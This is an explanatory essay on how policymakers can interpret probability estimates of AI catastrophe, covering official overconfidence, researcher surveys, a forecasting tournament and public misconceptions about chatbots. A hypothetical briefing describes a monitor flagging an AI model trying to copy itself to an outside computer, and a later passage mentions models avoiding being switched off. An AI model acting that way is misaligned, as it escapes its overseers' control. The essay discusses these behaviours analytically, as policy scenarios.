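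Adopting an official scale wouldn't solve the problem, because none was built for rare disasters. The lowest category on the climate panel's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so a one-in-200 chance of catastrophe would get the same label as a one-in-a-million chance. A developer could instead define the outcome and give a range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year". It should keep the same format in later reports, since people give different estimates when asked for "1 in X" than when asked for a percentage. A developer that can't justify even a wide range also can't justify calling the risk "very low".

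### How often officials are right when they feel sure

A numerical estimate can be checked later. Friedman checked 63,130 of them in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of officials at four military colleges. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries, and about three quarters were serving military officers. Between 2015 and 2023, each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

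When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. They answered 0% or 100% in 6,835 cases and were wrong in more than a quarter of them.

Friedman compared the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and with 775 people recruited online who took the same survey as one of the college classes.

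| Stated probability | How often true: officials | How often true: tournament volunteers | How often true: people recruited online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The officials did about as well as the online group, although the subject was their career. The tournament volunteers did much better, but they answered different questions, so that comparison is less direct.

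Friedman graded each official with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while an answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. About 16% scored worse than they could have expected from picking probabilities at random.

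The officials had useful knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but they lost the benefit of it by being too sure. Their average score on the statements they rated at 90% was about 0.35, and it would have improved to just under 0.25 if they had said 57%. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

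Whether the officials used words or numbers also made little difference. Some answered with phrases from an American intelligence scale, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. They were even more overconfident about forecasts than about current facts, though the forecasts may have been harder.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they read. In one experiment, Friedman asked half of a group for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chances of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of the questions.

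Whoever writes the question can therefore influence the answer. If a committee asks officials how likely a company is to lose control of its AI system, their answers will probably be a little too high, and the same is true if it asks how likely the company's safeguards are to work. A committee could put each question to half of its advisers and check whether the two averages add up to 100%. The 10-point excess comes from ordinary political and military questions, though, and it could be much smaller for an event that most people put near 1%.

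A short lesson on overconfidence improved officials' estimates. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, along with a graph of their results, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The reading took two minutes on average. Those who did it scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers.

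Two minutes of training closed about 40% of the gap between the officials' average score and the score of someone who always says 50%. That is a good result for so little time, but the trained officials still scored worse on average. Each official took only one survey, so we don't know whether the effect would last a week, let alone until a crisis. The colleges have since added the training to their core courses, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*.

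Friedman warns that these were survey answers and that official products can look quite different. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident overall. Those analysts had time to think and colleagues to review their drafts, whereas a minister who asks for a view in a meeting gets something closer to a survey answer.

The study also ends with advice that would be dangerous to apply to AI without thinking. Friedman tells officials to treat the chances of something they consider unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. An official who followed this literally would raise a 1% estimate of human extinction to near 40%. The advice makes sense for his survey, where statements that officials rated at 10% were true about a third of the time. For a rare kind of event, someone who is less certain should move their estimate towards the rate at which such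 events happen, which may be far below 10%. No such rate exists for an AI catastrophe, so we can't tell from Friedman's results whether a 1% estimate is too low or too high. The results are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims certainty in either direction.

### What numbers do to decisions

Some intelligence analysts resist stating probabilities as numbers because they fear that a precise figure will make a guess look scientific and lead leaders to act on it too readily. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials and 1,458 members of the public.

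Participants read about proposed operations and rated their support on a seven-point scale. In one scenario, special forces had rehearsed a rescue of three American aid workers held by ISIS. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound in Syria, that a rescue was "very likely" to succeed if they were there, and that harm to civilians was "unlikely". Others read 65%, 80% and 35% instead. The other scenarios involved a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents.

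The numbers didn't make people more eager to act. Among the public, support for acting fell by about half a point. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and willingness to wait for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But in the main group of 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, support fell by only 0.10 on average, which could easily be chance.

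The paper's abstract states without qualification that numbers make decision makers less willing to support risky actions, but the evidence for officials is narrower. The main group became more cautious about the version of the hostage scenario that both groups read, with a fall of 0.92 points, but showed no clear change in the other two scenarios.

The choice of numbers may explain part of the effect. Friedman and colleagues translated "unlikely" as 35%, but they also cite a review of earlier research in which people typically took the word to mean about 16%. Participants who read "35%" may therefore have pictured roughly twice the danger to civilians as those who read "unlikely". If so, the numbers made people cautious mainly by correcting an underestimate of the risk, rather than by being precise. That would still be a reason to use numbers.

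Using numbers did make officials less accurate when they had to produce estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the main group and another 1,561 members of the public estimated the chances that various statements were true, some with percentages and some with seven phrases. The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced this gap to 6% or 8%. Those using percentages gave more extreme answers, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those using phrases. Most of the difference came from the worst forecasters, and among the better half it was not statistically significant. Switching back to words wouldn't solve the problem, since the officials in Friedman's later study were also badly overconfident when they used words.

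This evidence favours giving policymakers numerical probabilities about AI, provided the people who produce them have had some training and feedback. The evidence is weaker for catastrophic risk than for ordinary decisions, because the scenarios used only moderate or high probabilities. No participant had to react to a figure like 0.1%, which one official might treat as zero and another as an emergency.

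### Reading a briefing

Suppose a minister receives a short briefing about a new AI model. The company's monitoring system, which wrongly flags only one session in 1,000, has flagged an attempt by the model to copy itself to an outside computer. Officials think a serious incident is possible but unlikely, and are certain that existing safeguards would contain it.

The briefing gives a low false alarm rate but leaves out how many sessions the system checked and how often real attempts occur. At that rate, the system would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions. A minister who sees an error rate without a base rate should ask for the base rate, and be suspicious if the writers seem not to have thought about it.

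"Possible but unlikely" doesn't give a number, a time period or a definition of a serious incident. The minister could ask everyone who approved the sentence to write down privately what probability they had in mind, which is how Kent discovered that his board disagreed. If the answers range from 2% to 40%, the officials haven't yet reached a judgment that the minister can use. The minister may also take "unlikely" to mean "you don't need to act", even if nobody has openly said so. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey probabilities, while numbers do the opposite.

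The minister should be more worried when officials say they are certain about the safeguards than if they had given an estimate of 85%. She can ask how often they have been right when they were certain before. If they have kept no record, Friedman's results suggest she should assume that they are wrong fairly often when they feel certain.

The briefing also considers only one explanation for the alarm. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that the analysts might have done better if they had estimated the probability of each explanation side by side. Here, the model may have tried to copy itself, an engineer may have been running a test, or the monitoring system may have misread an ordinary backup. Officials who have to divide 100% among these explanations can't assign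 a high probability to every one.

Officials should also make clear how well supported their estimates are. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. An estimate of 5% may rest on years of incident reports or on one conversation, and new evidence should change it much more easily in the second case. A range around the figure can show this difference, although readers often ignore ranges.

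Finally, the minister should compare the briefing with the document behind it, especially if an aide used a chatbot to summarise it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how 19 language models put numbers on 11 probability expressions, and the models varied most on "possible". A few matched words with numbers no more consistently than chance. Human aides can also change the probability a document expresses without noticing. Engineers may write that they "cannot rule out" a successful escape, an aide may summarise this as "unlikely", and the minister may then tell parliament that the risk is low.

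## How far to trust an estimate of AI catastrophe

A minister who asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe will probably hear one of a few percentages that recur in news reports and policy debates. Most of them come from surveys of AI researchers, a forecasting tournament in 2022, or researchers who stated a number in public. These numbers are records of what people believed rather than measurements of the danger, and they depend heavily on who answered and how the question was worded.

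### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figure, 5%, comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

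The median is the middle answer. The mean is the sum of all the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can pull it up. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. A campaigner for an AI law could quote 16% and an opponent 5%, and both would be reporting the survey correctly.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines reported the survey's result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. It also set no deadline, so one researcher may have been thinking of the next 20 years and another of the next thousand.

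AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, ran it again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the same question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median had doubled from 5%, while the mean had risen by about two points. People who guess at a probability tend to pick round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of answers change. It would therefore be misleading to say that researchers now consider the danger twice as great.

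Only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to the newer survey replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to do so. In the discussion thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered how much this could have skewed the 2023 results, in which about 40% of respondents put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be only about 20%. In the newer survey, 51% put the risk that high. The same correction would roughly halve that share, but about 26% of these researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more.

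Christiano assumed the factor of three, and nobody knows the real one. The newer survey also probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. Self-selection can change the average a lot. People who had come to a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly different version of the question.

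Wording also affects specialists' answers. In the newer survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. Differences in the definitions may explain part of the 56-year gap, but a group whose answers to such similar questions differ this much probably doesn't have a precise view about extinction.

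### Numbers from individual researchers

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at greater than 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this correctly in its body. But the summary at the top attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period from the next decade, which runs to 2036, to "this decade", which ends in about 2030.

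*Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects other statements from the same debate. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams may not be more pessimistic than Irving overall. If he thought such measures were 80% likely and would remove nearly all the danger, his overall estimate would be about 14%.

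Lists of estimates of AI catastrophe usually leave out the conditions attached to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that people mean different things by "doom".

Some estimates of catastrophe also count much milder events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the years to 2030. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. AI-assisted fraud that killed nobody could qualify if losses exceeded $100 billion. A legislator who hears "10%" from this study and "10%"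 from the survey of AI researchers may think the figures confirm each other, but they describe different events over different periods.

### A tournament on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered estimates with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Each first made forecasts in private, then spent three further stages discussing the questions in teams, writing down their reasons and revising their forecasts.

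The organisers paid prizes for the comments that teammates found most useful. They couldn't reward accuracy about extinction, so on those questions they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This gave participants a reason to think carefully, but they could also do well by predicting the consensus even if it was wrong.

The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from an interview with the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, which Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *#200*. The first two rows cover only the AI specialists, and the other two cover specialists in every subject.

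| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (first forecasts) | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes human extinction (final forecasts) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

These figures are easy to mix up. At one point in the interview, Karger himself gave 6% and 1% as the two groups' estimates for AI, apparently from memory, but those are their estimates for extinction from any cause. IDM gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as about 3%, but that is the specialists' figure, and the superforecasters' was about eight times lower.

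Months of argument did little to bring the groups together. The gap on AI narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but only because both estimates fell. The specialists' estimate was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and still 8 times at the end. Karger thought news during those months might explain some of the change.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because events wouldn't soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, since someone who sincerely thinks the danger is decades away would also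 make ordinary forecasts for next year. The second is stronger evidence, because the researchers could compare these estimates with the other participants' actual forecasts.

The tournament's design may also have contributed. Participants argued in online comment threads, which some later criticized as a poor way to resolve such complicated disagreements. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists were also more likely to have attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement (42% against 9%), in which concern about extinction is common. Others in the same professions might have given lower estimates.

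To find out whether more discussion would help, the institute brought together 22 people with strong views. The worried group put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject but hardly converged, although Karger thought they came to understand each other's arguments well. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the dispute. Even the best one would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

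The two groups agreed that there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Their estimates of catastrophe were also closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as AI halving the human population. The worried group then said 40% and the sceptics 30%. A forecast for a thousand years deserves even less trust than one for 2100. Still, a minister who heard only the sceptics' 0.1% would wrongly assume that they considered AI harmless, when much of their disagreement with the other group was about timing.

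It isn't clear which group in the tournament deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, and in this tournament they underestimated how much companies would soon spend on training AI models. Specialists know more about the technology, but many chose their field because they already thought it was important or dangerous.

### The same people, two very different answers

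The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public and found that their estimates depended heavily on how it asked. It first asked for the percentage chance that humans would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and disease, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The researchers then asked the same people for the chance in the form "1 in X", and this time also showed them eight or ten events with known probabilities, including very rare ones such as death by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

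The first answer, 5%, was 750,000 times as high as the second, 1 in 15 million. For AI alone, the ratio was 600,000. People sometimes quote the 750,000 figure in arguments about AI, but it comes from the question about extinction from any cause.

The researchers changed the form of the question and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which of them lowered the answers. The drop is often described as a format effect, which means that the form of a question changes the probability people give. The form may well have mattered, because people usually see percentages for fairly likely events, such as rain or an election win, and odds of one in a million for lotteries. But people were also answering for a second time, and may have taken this as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

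To separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format, researchers would need to assign people at random to four groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, "1 in X" without examples and "1 in X" with examples. If only the examples lowered the estimates, the two groups that saw them would give similar low answers, whereas if only the format did, the two "1 in X" groups would.

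In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained, so the examples influenced at least some of the answers. Karger pointed out that these people may have been badly calibrated, or may have been trying to say that the risk was as low as the list allowed.

Neither median looks like a considered estimate. If the danger stayed the same in every period, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last over a billion years, longer than animals have existed. A 5% chance would mean about 1,500 years. The danger may change as technology does, so this doesn't prove either figure wrong, but few respondents probably had either implication in mind. It seems more likely that they thought extinction was "unlikely" and then looked for a number that sounded unlikely in the required format.

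An official's estimate can also be hard to interpret. In a podcast interview, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she was an optimist and would err towards a lower risk. She then put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 15%, five times the AI specialists' median in the tournament. She may have believed that figure, in which case it was odd to call herself an optimist, or she may have meant "not very likely" and picked a number that seemed to express it. A committee would need to know which she meant before using 15% in a cost-benefit analysis.

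When Karger gave his interview in 2024, the institute hadn't tested how much the form and the examples affect specialists and superforecasters. One of its employees argued that the effect would be smaller for these groups than for the public, because most specialists had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

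Researchers can test ways of asking for estimates on rare events whose probabilities they already know. For example, they can ask for the chance of dying by lightning in several ways and see which gives the most accurate answers. Karger reported that early results from a few hundred people suggested some methods were better than others. Even if these results hold up, someone who estimates deaths from lightning well might still be badly wrong about AI.

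Researchers can also misread their own numbers. In 2025 the institute gave its panel of experts three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 23%, but so should one who thought there was a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. Only the second expert thinks there is a serious chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". A co-author of the report initially defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but in December 2025 the institute changed the report to describe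 them as predicted votes.

The critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and respondents couldn't choose anything slower. The institute replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the "slow" scenario. The dispute was about AI progress, not catastrophe, but a policymaker who saw only "experts say 23%" could not have noticed either problem.

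### The case for ignoring the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base decisions on any of these estimates. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they argue that nobody has a good enough reason for any particular probability of extinction from AI.

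If there are no similar past events to count, a forecaster might try to calculate the risk from a theory instead. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one will hit the Earth. But no agreed model connects progress in AI and the decisions of companies and governments to the end of humanity.

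A forecaster without past cases or a theory could still point to a good forecasting record, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, yet note that the middle half of AI specialists' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. When participants explained how powerful AI could lead to disaster, they mostly speculated and didn't use quantitative models.

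The essay also argues that if a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it leaves people who would have benefited worse off and owes them a justification beyond somebody's intuition. In this view, a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Critics are right that these estimates lack the kind of support that estimates for asteroids or car accidents have, but they overstate their case when they say that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about AI risk. In the follow-up to the tournament, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They thought such a finding was very unlikely, and they might not have kept their word. Still,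 a tenfold increase is a large response to one piece of evidence, and evaluators can look for that evidence without waiting for a disaster.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also give several reasons why forecasters might overstate the danger but deliberately leave out reasons why they might understate it. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case. That may be a good rule for making laws, but it has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high. Someone could equally argue that companies should have to show a potentially dangerous product is safe.

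The essay says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about this either. It is sometimes easier to judge whether a policy would raise or lower a danger than to judge the danger's size. For example, a passenger can know that a seat belt makes a ride safer without knowing how dangerous the car is. But whether restrictions on AI would make extinction more likely is also in dispute, and the essay leaves its argument for this claim to a later essay.

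### Deciding without a number

Karger answers critics of forecasting by arguing that policymakers already rely on forecasts, even if they never state them. Legislators who hold a hearing on AI and extinction assume that the risk is large enough to deserve their time. If they write down a number, others can at least see where they disagree.

A safety rule might cost $1 billion and halve the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. On those figures alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion saves an average of $1 billion. A legislator who rejects the rule because she thinks nobody can know the probability is acting as if it were below 0.2%, unless she also has other reasons, such as doubting that the rule would work.

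A legislator doesn't need a precise estimate if the rule is worth its cost whether the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.5% or 12%. If the rule cost $50 billion, the chance would have to be above 10% to justify it, and her vote would depend on which estimate she believed. An unreliable estimate can therefore be good enough to decide on a cheap policy but not on an expensive one.

Karger similarly suggests checking whether a recommendation depends on whether the specialists or the superforecasters are right, and being less confident in it if it does. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but they add that a policy should be helpful even if the risk is negligible. This condition is much stricter and needs its own justification. It would exclude the $1 billion rule if preventing the disaster were its only benefit, however little the rule cost compared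 with the possible loss.

A legislator who has to put a number on the chance of AI catastrophe might copy one from a headline, or say 5% when another form of the question would have led her to say one in a million. It may help to start with a policy and ask whether the chance is high enough to justify it. The wording of the question can still influence her answer, but this approach shows which differences between estimates matter to the decision.

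A committee should also ask what a forecaster assumed governments would do. She might put the chance of catastrophe at 1% because she expects strict regulation, but at 8% without any. A minister who cites the 1% as a reason not to regulate is misusing it, because that figure assumes strict regulation. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that the risk from a large asteroid may be low partly because people would try to divert it, and that this is hardly a reason not to try. The committee can avoid the problem by asking for one estimate with the policy and one without it, though the forecaster may be equally unsure about both.

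### Treating a median as a measurement, or a dispute as reassurance

A survey of AI researchers can show what they believe about the risk of extinction, but it would not justify a minister telling parliament that "the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, according to a survey of AI researchers". AI Impacts got answers from 1,489 people, so the share who gave at least 10% has a margin of error of only about 2.5 points. This margin describes how precisely the survey measured opinion among people like those who replied. If they all shared a mistaken assumption, a survey ten times as large would still reflect it, with a smaller margin of error.

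More estimates from similar sources may not help, because later forecasters have often read the earlier ones. The reading material for the tournament, for example, listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models gave a median of 10% when asked the survey question, but they may well have been repeating published polls.

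A minister would also be wrong to conclude that there is nothing to worry about because experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 25%. Disagreement about the size of a danger isn't evidence that the danger is zero. If two engineers put the chance of a bridge collapsing this year at 1% and 20%, their disagreement wouldn't make anyone feel safer driving across it.

Suppose the minister gives the sceptics' 0.1% estimate in the follow-up study a 90% chance of being right, and the worried group's 25% a 10% chance. Her own estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.1% plus 0.1 × 25%, or about 2.6%. To keep it below 0.2%, she would have to give the worried group less than about a 0.4% chance of being right. She could reach a figure that low by studying the group's arguments and finding them very weak, but not just by observing that people disagree.

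Anyone could abuse this calculation by announcing a 99.9% risk to raise the average. The minister should therefore weight each published number by what the person knows about AI, how well they have forecast other things and whether their argument survives criticism, not by how reasonable the number sounds. To do that, she needs some understanding of the technology herself.

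## Understanding how AI systems work

Policymakers need to know roughly where the behaviour of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes from. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives the model a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and then adjusts the numbers so that the right word becomes a little more likely. After repeating this over an enormous amount of text, developers train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. The model's answer to a question about tax law comes from this training rather than from code written to answer such questions. Developers can look at every number in the finished model, but they usually can't tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation, so they have to test it. Companies also turn models into agents by giving them tools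 to run programs, send messages and change files, which means a mistake can damage a real system rather than only mislead a reader.

Tests can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. A minister who hears that a model failed such a test should ask how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

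People make a reasoning error when they draw a conclusion that wouldn't follow even if their picture of AI were right. Not knowing any of this isn't a reasoning error in itself.

### What the public believes about chatbots

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work. The answers below come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the education scholar Punya Mishra.

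| Question | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text (86%) | Play video games, or control robots (5% each) |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules for it (33%) |
| What is it doing when it answers? | Guessing the next words from patterns it learned (28%) | Looking up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
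| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up (51%) | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

On the third question, another 21% thought chatbots follow a script of prewritten responses, so about two thirds of Americans believed that a chatbot's answer already exists before anyone asks the question. A further 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

The survey probably makes these beliefs look firmer than they are. The four shares for the third question add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents couldn't answer "don't know". Only 28% picked the right answer, close to the 25% expected if everyone had guessed at random. But random guessing would also have given the database answer about 25%, so that explanation must have convinced many people.

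Many chatbots can search the web before they answer, so a person who has watched one do this might reasonably say that it looks things up. But the model still composes the answer itself and can misreport the page it found.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how chatbots work. Among regular users, 27% answered the third question correctly and 44% chose the database. People who didn't use AI were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is (52% against 49%), but a gap that small could easily be chance. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults has since found that 49% use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). There is little reason to expect that the spread of chatbots alone has corrected these mistakes.

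Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but his analysis doesn't compare how much people with different beliefs trusted chatbots.

### What officials say about themselves

We know less about elected officials, because surveys have mostly asked them for opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and another 504 in 2023. Over half (52% in the paper's summary, 54% in its results) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, while about 30% said they would.

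Many of these officials had little reason to study the subject, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years. State legislators now face such decisions. In 2026, they had introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states by the time Transformer published *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a news report on technical expertise in the US Congress.

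Officials also often answered "I don't know" when Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. The share was 26% for international conflicts, 24% for the chance of a war between great powers, and 22% for the American economy. These answers are weak evidence of how well officials understood the technology, because someone who understood it perfectly might still correctly say they don't know whether it will make a great-power war more likely by 2050.

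A more recent poll of Ohio's state legislators, in March 2026, was very small, with only 40 of the 132 members answering. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, most respondents used AI in their work, 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more, and 39% about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. The published percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one Democrat could change that party's result by about seven points.

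The poll asked about AI use and policy, and none of its reported questions tested respondents' knowledge of how AI works. Axios describes the results as a sign of confusion, but a legislator can understand AI well and still be undecided about its use in homework.

It isn't clear whether anyone has given legislators such a test. Their scores would be hard to predict, since British MPs did better than the public on the coin question but no better on the virus test. Officials' ratings of their own knowledge aren't a good substitute. An official who says she is poorly informed may have learned enough to notice what she doesn't know, and one who uses a chatbot every day may feel well informed and still think it is a database.

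A useful test of how well officials understand AI would include a "don't know" option and ask them how sure they are of any other answer. It could then distinguish officials who don't know how a model works from those who are confident in a false belief about it. The first group will probably ask for a briefing, but the second may not see why they need one.

### Whether knowing more helps

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. In 2022, about 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. An adviser then usually recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and decided at random whether its advice was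 right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's AI background, based on a two-question quiz and how much the person had heard about and used AI. People with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time after advice from the algorithm. This rose to 25% among people with higher scores, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

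The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The quiz made up only a fifth of the score, and just 25 of 9,016 people got both questions right, so a high score mostly reflects exposure to AI rather than knowledge of it. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 16% figure at the top depends on very few people. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants identified aircraft correctly only 53% of the time in the practice rounds, against 50% for guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

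The changes participants made on the algorithm's advice are a better sign that background helps. Participants with little AI background, who did worst in practice, corrected a mistake in only about half of their changes and otherwise replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% of changes were corrections.

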